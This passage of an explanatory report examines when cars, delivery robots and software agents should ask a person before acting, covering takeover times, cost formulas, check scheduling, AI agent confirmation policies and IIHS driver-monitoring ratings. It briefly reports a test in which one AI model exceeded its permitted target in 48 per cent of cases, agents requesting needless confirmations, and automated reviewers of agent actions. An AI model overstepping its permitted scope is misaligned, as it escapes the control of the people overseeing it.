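If a warning comes very early and nothing seems to be wrong, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. It could allow more time for a driver using a phone in a busy lane than for one already watching an empty road. The car would have to predict this accurately before the driver had done anything, and the measures that might reveal what a driver is thinking, such as heart rate, are still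 unproven for this purpose.

### What a Level 3 car does while it waits

UN Regulation No 157 sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep to their lane on motorway-type roads. It calls the request to take over a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues the demand and keeps driving.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. After at least 10 seconds, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

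The driver can take over at any point. Taking hold of the wheel is enough to end the demand only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, so that a reflexive grab doesn't end it. If the car or its automation fails severely, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting 10 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

Ten seconds is slightly more than the 9.25 that a driver holding a phone in traffic would need on the figures above (3.25 for the takeover and 6 for the buffer). The slowest drivers in the unhurried experiments would have needed longer, but the car keeps steering until it has stopped. But a car stopped in a motorway lane, even with its hazard lights on, is a danger to its occupants and to the traffic behind it.

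The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres during the 10 seconds and 35 more while braking at the normal limit. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. The car can plan for the end of a motorway from its map, but it may not detect a fallen load half a kilometre away.

Few Level 3 cars have reached private drivers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. Carmakers can drop the option when they update a model, so buyers may no longer be able to order it on these cars at the end of 2026. The whole-journey Mercedes system that Germany approved in November 2026 is only Level 2.

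### Takeovers outside the simulator

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A simulator can show every participant the same wreck in the lane, but it cannot reproduce the fear of hitting it, and people who feel safe may not hurry. A session of about an hour also cannot recreate months of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for identifying which conditions slow drivers down than for measuring exactly how many seconds a takeover takes.

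The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time. Crashes are likely to come from these drivers and from very slow ones, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

Takeovers recorded on real roads can look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Eriksson and colleagues cite 0.84 seconds for Google's professional test drivers. But the reaction times of professionals whose job is to watch for failures are a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a newspaper would take over.

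The largest recent collection of takeovers comes from ordinary drives with Level 2 systems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from the 10 seconds before and after each one. They studied 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off. The moment the system switches off is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how quickly drivers respond.

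It is also a poor sign of safety. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, meaning how long until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

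The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. A car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, whoever is driving, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if left on. The drivers also do not represent the general public, because the recordings came from the researchers' own drives and from volunteers using openpilot, a driver-assistance program. But the takeovers happened in real traffic, and they show that the danger often peaks after the person has formally taken control. Wang and Zhou want the car to keep assessing collision risk during this period.

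### What a few seconds cost in metres

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about a tenth of that:

| Time before the person acts | Car at 50 km/h | Robot at 1.5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds, the average in the combined studies | 38 metres | 4 metres |
| 6 seconds | 83 metres | 9 metres |
| 10 seconds | 139 metres | 15 metres |

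Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of the car. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it can stop in time if it brakes almost at once. If it instead alerts the driver to take over and the driver needs 2.7 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver touches the brake. Even a driver as quick as Google's professionals would hit the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. A remote driver would be slower, because the connection adds a delay.

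A slow takeover is much less of a problem for the robot, because a delay of 6 or even 60 seconds just makes the parcel late. The robot can usually stop within a step or two, and if it is still at the kerb, it can wait there while its operator looks at the picture.

Confirmation therefore suits actions that a product can postpone. A driver needs several seconds' warning to take over a moving car, which the car can give before roadworks or the end of a motorway marked on its map, but not when a pedestrian steps out in front of it.

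## When should a product ask, and when should it act or stop by itself?

A delivery robot waiting at a kerb has time to ask a person before it crosses, but having time isn't enough reason to ask. Each question interrupts someone, who may still miss the danger. Whether a machine should ask depends on how often it is wrong, how often the person would catch the mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

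### The value of one question

For a single decision, asking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if a wrong proposal goes ahead, and *k* is the loss from asking.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a robot's proposed crossings is unsafe, an unsafe crossing costs 1,000,000 units on average, and asking costs 1 unit. Without a person, the average loss is 10 units per crossing. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands overall and about 5 per cent late in a session. If the robot's operator did no better:

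- at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the prompt would save 1.36 units and be worth its cost
- at 5 per cent, it would save 0.5 units and not be worth it.

The break-even catch rate is 10 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the costs are invented and the catch rates come from people reading commands on a screen.

The formula also leaves out wrong refusals. If the operator refuses 2 per cent of safe crossings and each needless wait costs 20 units, that adds 0.4 units to the cost of asking. The total is then 1.4 units, more than the 1.36 the prompt saves.

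### Sometimes the robot should stay put

The formula compares asking with acting alone, but a robot can also decide not to cross, perhaps because there is a longer route with a traffic light. Whether it should cross at all depends on what the crossing is worth. The table uses the same invented robot and a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, and ignores wrong refusals:

| Choice | Average result if crossing is worth 5 units | If crossing is worth 20 units |
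|---|---|---|
| Cross without asking | −5 | 10 |
| Ask, and cross if the operator agrees | −4.64 | 10.36 |
| Stay on this side | 0 | 0 |

When the crossing is worth only 5 units, asking is better than crossing without asking, but staying put is better than both. Asking would become the best choice only if the operator caught more than 60 per cent of unsafe crossings. A designer who considers only whether to add a prompt could therefore approve an action that the product shouldn't take at all.

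### What one prompt does to the next

Asking more often can make each request less useful, because people check less carefully as prompts accumulate. Suppose a software agent takes 100 actions in a session, of which 10 are consequential and 90 are routine. If nobody checks them, the average loss is 10 units for each consequential action and 0.1 units for each routine one.

If the agent asks about all 100 actions and the user catches 5 per cent of the mistakes, the prompts prevent about 5 units of harm and interrupt the user 100 times. If it asks only about the ten consequential actions and the user catches 17 per cent, as the testers did early in their sessions, the prompts prevent 17 units, more than three times as much, with only 10 interruptions.

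The harm from a prompt therefore includes its effect on later ones. The testers' catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over some 50 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a point per prompt if the fall was steady. With 20 consequential actions still to come, an unnecessary prompt would then add about 0.5 units of harm from missed mistakes to the 1 unit from the interruption.

Asking less often may not restore attention. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't make participants more likely to refuse. Cutting hundreds of prompts to ten might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

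### Double approval against override

Once a person has answered, the product needs a rule for combining the answer with its own assessment. Suppose a robot wrongly classifies 1 per cent of unsafe crossings as safe, and a person wrongly approves 5 per cent of them. Under double approval, the robot crosses only if both make this mistake, which happens 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. Under override, the person's answer decides, so the robot wrongly crosses 5 per cent of the time, five times as often as if it decided alone.

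The 0.05 per cent figure assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the robot's, which is unlikely if the operator sees only the robot's video. If the operator misses half of the dangers that the robot misses, double approval fails 0.5 per cent of the time, ten times as often. If the operator misses all of them, it fails 1 per cent of the time and the operator adds nothing. The failure rate can go higher only if the robot itself gets worse, for instance because its designers relax its standards, expecting the operator to catch its mistakes.

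Double approval causes more wrong refusals than override, because either the machine or the person can stop the robot. Suppose the machine refuses 2 per cent of safe crossings and the person refuses 4 per cent. If their errors are independent, double approval wrongly stops the robot at about 5.9 per cent of safe crossings, compared with 4 per cent under override.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed crossings are unsafe. Switching from double approval to override would then let the robot make about 17 more safe crossings, which the machine had wrongly blocked, but also about 5 more unsafe ones. Few people would accept that at a road. Guide dog teams use double approval at the kerb, where a wrong "go" could kill the handler. People might accept override for a robot that keeps stopping for plastic bags in an empty car park, where a wrong "go" does little harm.

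### Asking what the user wants

A product may be unsure what its user wants, as well as what is safe. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out when a program should then act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask first, or leave the user alone.

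If *p* is now the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility, or average value, of acting is

*p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted).

The same sum gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, and the program chooses the largest. Horvitz puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. These are invented ones for opening the calendar:

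| | User wants it | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Opening the calendar is then worth *p*, asking is worth 0.8 whatever *p* is, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8*p*. The program should do nothing if *p* is below 25 per cent, ask between 25 and 80 per cent, and open the calendar above 80 per cent.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted question is worth only 0.6, the range in which asking is best shrinks to 40 to 75 per cent. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers that threshold.

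LookOut also timed its questions. Horvitz found that users spent longer on long messages before they were ready to deal with the calendar, so the program waited longer before asking about those. If the user ignored a question, LookOut treated this as a no, apologised and withdrew the question. It waited longer for an answer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help.

Doing a smaller part of the job can be better than asking or guessing. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, a robot at a kerb could move to get a better view before asking anyone.

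Horvitz's calculation suits a calendar better than a road crossing. Users generally know whether they want a meeting, so asking them has, in effect, a catch rate close to 100 per cent, whereas an operator asked whether a road is clear may be wrong.

### Where to check in a long task

A software agent that books a trip may take dozens of steps, and one early mistake can spoil all the later ones. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a ten-step task finishes without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extends the decision about whether to ask a single question to a series of steps.

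They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Participants usually dealt with mistakes in the same order:

1. Confirm: the user compares the agent's result with what they expected.
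2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent what to change.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from the mistaken step onwards.

The model finds the schedule of checks that takes the least time on average. Let T(*i*, *j*) be the expected time to finish if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let V(*i*) be the shortest such time over all choices of *j*. Then

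T(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm + P(no mistake from *i* + 1 to *j*) × V(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first mistake is at *m*) × [time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + V(*m* − 1)].

If the work is right, the user continues from step *j*. If the first mistake was at step *m*, the user has to find and repair it, and the schedule continues from the last correct step. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards.

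Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. In their published schedule, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the agent does steps 4 and 5 without a pause between them. Applying the printed formula to the same numbers, however, gives that user checks only after steps 3 and 5. The example is therefore more useful for understanding the method than for finding the exact schedule.

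In the model, the best schedule places checks further apart when confirmations take longer, and closer together during a run of unreliable steps. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it checked almost every step when each had a 70 per cent chance of success or less, and checked only at the end when each had a 99 per cent chance.

### Forty-eight people and a simulated agent

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end.

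The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54 per cent, from about 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred these checks, 7 preferred checking at the end, and 2 had no preference. Each confirmation took 38 per cent less time, because users had to consider only the most recent steps.

Intermediate checks helped most when the mistake came early, cutting the time taken by about 29 per cent. They cut it by about 2 per cent when the mistake came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they increased the time by 4.5 per cent, because the user had spent time confirming good work and had little to redo.

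It is less clear how much the placement of the checks mattered, because participants compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end. In a separate simulation, the schedule was only slightly faster than the best policy of checking at random steps. When all the steps are about equally reliable, choosing roughly the right number of checks may bring most of the benefit.

The participants also waited while the agent worked, which took up 78 per cent of the total time. Someone doing other work in the meantime would have to return for every check, and might prefer one long review at the end to several interruptions.

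### When a yes is wrong

The model's weakest assumption is that a person who checks will find any mistake. Each time the person confirms, the model treats everything up to that point as correct. But in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, people failed to identify an existing mistake. In three of those trials, they noticed that something was wrong but couldn't find where it had started.

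Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the latest steps contain a mistake, and the user never rejects correct work. If the user catches 90 per cent of mistakes, approval lowers that chance to about 1.1 per cent. If the user catches only 13.6 per cent, the chance falls to about 8.8 per cent, so approval gives the agent very little information. The model would set the chance to zero in both cases and plan the remaining checks on that basis.

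The experiment couldn't show how much this matters when mistakes are rare. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look for them. As the agent improves, the model schedules fewer checks, which saves time but may leave users less practised at finding mistakes.

Counting only time is also a problem because some mistakes can't be undone. An agent can replace the wrong item in a shopping basket, but it can't take back an email that the recipient has read. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for factors such as money and risk, and possibly require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

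### What ChatGPT agent leaves to its user

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, already had compulsory checks in an agent it released in July 2025. ChatGPT agent operates a web browser and other tools for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document about the product's safety tests, and the help page OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describe four ways of handling risky steps:

- The agent asks for confirmation before it does something with effects in the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.
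- When a website requires a login, the agent pauses and the user takes over the browser to type the password. The system takes no screenshots while the user is in control.
- On sensitive sites, such as an email or bank account, a "watch mode" requires supervision. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.
- The agent should refuse some tasks altogether, such as transferring money between accounts.

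A list of consequential actions is crude, since buying a pencil and buying a car both count as purchases. But nobody has to estimate how often the agent is wrong, which is hard for rare mistakes. Actions are chosen for the list by how much harm they could do, and the product doesn't ask about the rest, which keeps the number of prompts down.

Unlike the other three, password takeover is meant to keep the password out of the agent's screenshots, so it is useful even if the user is no better than the agent at typing it. Watch mode has a weakness also seen in supervising a semi-autonomous car, which is that a user can seem attentive without paying attention. They can keep the conversation open and active without reading what the agent is doing.

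For later models, OpenAI made the list adjustable. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow written policies, which combine OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions with rules that outside developers can set for their products. OpenAI can correct the policy without retraining the model. But a developer who wants fewer interruptions can ask for fewer confirmations, within OpenAI's rules.

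### How often the agent remembers to ask

A confirmation policy works only if the agent follows it. OpenAI tests this by giving its models tasks in which they should ask first and counting how often they do. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
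|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 98 | 94 |

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The company also says the 91.0 per cent figure is too low, because the test often failed to recognise a confirmation.

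The models almost always asked before spending money and were less consistent elsewhere, which is appropriate if the general category contains less serious actions. GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation on 98 per cent of high-stakes messages in the test, and its failure to ask on about one in 50 is harder to justify.

These figures measure how often the agent asks, not how often the user catches the mistake. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of mistakes stopped. If the agent asks 94 per cent of the time and the user catches 13.6 per cent of the mistakes they are asked about, about 12.8 per cent of mistakes are stopped. Asking every time would raise this only to 13.6 per cent, whereas doubling the user's catch rate would raise it to about 25.6 per cent. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in how often users catch mistakes, although the system cards do not report that rate.

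An agent could also score 100 per cent by asking for confirmation every time. OpenAI separately tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it classes among deceptive behaviours found in an earlier model. A designer needs both rates, because unnecessary questions use up attention that users need for the necessary ones.

### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Programming agents take so many actions that even a short list of risky ones can produce constant prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code now sends many of these decisions to its automated checker, which the company calls a classifier. In this "auto mode", Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

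1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control, which stores earlier versions, lets the user review them and undo mistakes.
3. The classifier reviews the rest, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

The first two groups need no prompt because the possible loss is small. For the third, the classifier does the checking instead of the user, so the catch rate depends on the classifier, and each check takes much less effort.

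When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code normally looks for a safer way to do the task instead of stopping to ask. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, or shuts down if it is running where no user can answer. Anthropic also lists some actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending private code to an outside service. A user who wants one of these must leave auto mode or take over that step by running the command personally.

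The classifier's two stages show how a designer can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of another. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's own work. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut this to 0.4 per cent. But in Anthropic's test of 52 real cases, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

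If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions but lets through about 0.1 additional dangerous actions. At that rate, it is worth having only if a dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. That may be true for a damaged file that the user can restore, but it is unlikely to be true for a deleted customer database.

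In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might take a request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite the project's history. Horvitz would call this uncertainty about what the user wants, which is a good reason to ask because the user can answer reliably.

OpenAI made a similar change to its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the network, and needs approval only to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, these limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. With this second agent, Codex stops for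 human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

The reviewing agent approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, compared with the 97 per cent of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. Neither figure measures the catch rate.

### When the agent changes

A policy that suits one version of an agent may not suit the next, because the chance of a mistake changes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

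Even if a model made no mistakes in 1,000 test cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That is 300 times the error rate of the invented robot at the kerb, for which asking was already worthwhile at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. A clean test can support dropping prompts for actions that the user can undo, but it is much weaker support where a single mistake causes a loss of a million units.

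Companies that use GPT-6 Astra may have to decide for themselves when it should ask before acting. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI describes controls over which websites and programs the agent may use and when a person must confirm a consequential action. An administrator can estimate what a wrong payment would cost the company, but will rarely know how often the agent would make one or how often an employee would notice it.

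## Which designs make a person's check worth having?

A product that asks before acting can be designed to make it harder for a person to say yes without looking, or to limit the damage when they miss something. The table lists the main designs and what supports each.

| Design | Failure it addresses | What the case for it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a yes only while the person looks at the road | Answering without looking | Expert judgement; track tests show its limits |
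| Escalating alerts that end in a controlled stop | Long lapses of attention | A month's observation of 14 drivers |
| Steering that driver and car share | Leaving everything to the car | A survey of 1,260 owners |
| A control the person must keep holding | Attention that ends with the yes | Engineering practice |
| Asking what the person sees | Agreeing with the machine by default | Reasoning from known failures |
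| Showing the reason and the view behind it | Not knowing what to check | Reasoning from known failures |
| Fewer or more varied prompts | Habituation | Experiments with mixed results |
| Approving a plan | Too many small questions | Refusal rates in ordinary use |
| Undo | Mistakes nobody caught in time | Reasoning about costs |
| A machine veto | A wrong yes | Simulations of a guide robot |
| A second check | One person's oversight | Experiments in which it added little |

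### A yes that counts only while the driver is looking

A driver can confirm by tapping a pedal or pressing a button without looking at the road, so some designs could miss an inattentive driver. A car can track the driver's eyes with a camera and ignore any confirmation made while the driver is looking elsewhere.

IIHS tested something close to this when it rated 14 Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its test protocol, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), describes how:

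1. With the automation on, the test car follows another car until both stop.
2. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel but looks down at the middle of it.
3. After at least 10 seconds, the car in front pulls away.
4. The test car passes if it stays where it is.

Nine of the 14 systems met the requirement for automatic restarts. A system can pass by checking the driver's eyes, by never restarting by itself, or by having its automatic restart expire within 10 seconds, so a pass does not necessarily mean that it checks the driver's eyes. The Mercedes-Benz system passed even though it has no camera facing the driver, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

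A car could instead treat the driver's check as the confirmation. IIHS accepts a glance over the shoulder, a button press or use of the indicator as confirmation of a lane change. A driver who confirms with a glance has at least turned towards the blind spot. But people also look over their shoulder to talk to passengers or reach for things on the back seat, as Mueller and colleagues noted in their study of new Autopilot users. IIHS therefore requires an action that the car can distinguish from normal driving.

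IIHS did not measure how many unsafe manoeuvres either design would stop. On Volvo's test track, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. A camera can therefore be used to reject a confirmation from a driver who isn't looking, but not from one who is looking without thinking about what they see.

Cameras also can't always see the driver's eyes. In the Autopilot study, trained annotators couldn't tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the mildest alerts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. A car's own camera may do better, but the designer still needs a rule for when it fails. A car that assumes drivers are inattentive when it can't see their eyes may stop a careful driver in sunglasses from confirming anything, but one that assumes they are attentive lets a driver defeat the check by covering the lens. IIHS prefers the cautious rule, under which a car must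 refuse to start the automation or give a warning within 5 seconds if the driver covers the camera before switching the automation on.

### Alerts that become harder to ignore

Checking the driver's eyes at the moment of confirmation doesn't help if the car is not asking anything. Level 2 cars therefore remind inattentive drivers to watch the road. To meet all of IIHS's criteria, a car whose driver has looked down and let go of the wheel must

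- give two types of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds,
- add a third type, such as pulsing the brakes, or begin to slow down within 20 seconds,
- begin slowing to a stop, or to 16 km/h or less, within 35 seconds,
- send a call for help, and
- lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip, once the driver has taken over.

A car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. Some systems act much sooner. Lexus Teammate, for example, gave audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Three other systems, one from Lexus and two from Genesis, took no emergency action.

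The type of alert matters because a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see a message, and one who is watching the road may look away to read it. Autopilot's mildest alert was a silent message on the central screen, lasting about three seconds, that reminded drivers to pay attention to driving. It drew their eyes away from the road. In the 10 seconds before it appeared, drivers spent 77 per cent of their time looking at the road and 12 per cent looking at the screen. During the alert, the share for the road fell to 56 per cent and the share for the screen rose to 32 per cent.

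The evidence that stronger measures deter people is encouraging but limited. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, but most came from one driver, and the study had no comparison group with different alerts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, which suggests that slowing the car down alone would not have deterred them.

Drivers didn't become quicker to put their hands back on the wheel when an alert began. But by the fourth week, those who let go again soon after an alert did so about a second earlier than in the first week. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could count recent alerts and escalate faster for a driver who keeps triggering them. They also think earlier alerts might leave less time for distraction, but say this needs testing.

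### What IIHS found in 14 systems

IIHS rated each system in seven categories and gave it penalty points for anything less than "good". This table combines the results on IIHS's ratings page with the points in its protocol:

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
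| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Lane changes | 12 | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| Restarting after a stop | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Safety features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| **Overall** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **11** | |

The 12 good ratings for lane changes give only limited support for confirmation, because a system that cannot change lanes by itself also gets a good rating. Only GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving could change lanes without any action from the driver. IIHS determined this from owners' manuals or by asking manufacturers, so the rating shows whether a car needs the driver's input but not whether drivers look before they give it.

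Confirmation also has little effect on the overall result. A car that changes lanes without asking gets 5 penalty points, and a system with up to 9 can still be rated good overall. A car that does not adequately monitor the driver's head, eyes or hands gets 30 points. These weights are expert judgements, but they fit the evidence that a driver's confirmation is worth little if the driver isn't paying attention.

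A system can get a poor overall rating from IIHS without being bad at keeping drivers attentive. Both Ford systems did better than the rest on driver monitoring and got a good rating for their reminders. IIHS gave them 73 and 70 penalty points, but 50 of each system's points were for safety features, such as whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or automatic braking switched off. Without those 50 points, both would have been rated acceptable.

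IIHS expected carmakers to improve quickly, in some cases with a simple software update. The Tesla software it tested predated the company's December 2023 recall, so the Tesla results may not describe the same cars today. In January 2026, IIHS still listed only these 14 systems, all from the 2021 to 2024 model years. None of the news items IIHS lists from May to late October 2026 announces new safeguard ratings.

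Carmakers can also win IIHS's highest award without a good safeguard rating. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the Tesla Model Y qualified on its crash test results, headlights and crash prevention. IIHS plans to extend the award to features that detect signs of impairment, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

### Letting the driver steer too

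Cooperative steering is meant to keep the driver involved from the start, whereas alerts respond after the driver has stopped paying attention. If a driver steers slightly away from a lorry within the lane, a cooperative system keeps helping. Other systems stop helping as soon as the driver turns the wheel, which may teach drivers not to steer.

In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while the GM and Tesla systems were not. Owners watched videos of a car from the same manufacturer as their own, first on an empty stretch of road and then overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer. They said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

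| Situation in the video | Owners of cooperative systems more likely to steer to one side by | Owners of cooperative systems less likely to have both hands off the wheel by |
|---|---|---|
| No other vehicles nearby | 36 per cent | 3 per cent (not significant) |
| Pickup and trailer on the lane line | 26 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Pickup and trailer that had been weaving | 29 per cent | 48 per cent |

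The reductions of 40 and 48 per cent are small in absolute terms, because few owners in either group said they would keep both hands off the wheel. In the two situations with the pickup, about 9 or 10 per cent of GM and Tesla owners said they would, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners.

The survey recorded what owners said they would do rather than what they did. Owners had also chosen their own cars, so people who like to steer may have been more likely to buy a Ford or a Nissan. Each group included only two makes, so other differences between the makes could explain the result.

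In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller says drivers may hesitate to steer because repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance. But most GM and Tesla owners believed their system stayed on when they steered. They may have learned to avoid the nuisance without noticing its cause, though the survey can't show this.

The argument for switching off is that the driver should always know who is steering, but the owners' mistaken beliefs suggest that this design doesn't make that clear either. Some cooperative steering systems resist the driver's steering so strongly that people complain of having to fight them. Making drivers hold the wheel didn't reduce crashes on Volvo's track, so any benefit probably depends on the driver making steering decisions as well as touching the wheel.

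### Holding a button to keep moving

A confirmation takes a moment, but the action it approves may last much longer. A hold-to-move control requires the person's approval throughout, because the product moves only while they press a button or lever. Many lawnmowers have a bar on the handle that works this way.

An operator could hold down a "go" button while a delivery robot crossed a road. If they saw a car, they would only have to release the button to stop the robot. The robot would also stop if the operator fainted or walked away from the desk.

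But a lost connection would have the same effect as letting go, so a weak phone signal could stop a robot in front of a car. The operator also has to stay with one robot for the whole crossing, which makes the design expensive for a large fleet.

People can hold a control without paying attention, or use an object to hold it in their place. IIHS's testers strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel to see whether a car registers it as a driver's hand. Hold-to-move therefore works best for slow movements that can safely stop at any point, with the person close enough to see what is happening, such as a car parking itself while its driver stands beside it.

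### Asking what the person sees

"Proceed?" is a leading question that the operator can answer with a tap. "How many vehicles are coming?" requires the operator to count or guess, and the robot can check the answer against its sensors. If the operator answers "none" while the robot is tracking a van, the robot should stay at the kerb.

Operators could still learn to answer by habit. If 19 out of 20 streets are empty, someone who always answers "none" will be right 95 per cent of the time. The Waymo agent in Austin was also asked about what was visible and gave the wrong answer.

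A better prompt might have asked whether the vehicle was a school bus and then whether its red lights were flashing, and allowed "I can't tell" as an answer to each. The car would wait until it had a clear answer to both. This would take longer, which is acceptable for a stationary car with a remote agent but not for a driver about to change lanes.

### Showing the reason for the request

A person checks better if they know why the product is asking and what it will do next. The Austin prompt could have added, "The car has stopped. If you answer no, it may drive past." A robot at a kerb that plans to cross two roads should show both crossings, because people tend to miss an extra action they don't expect.

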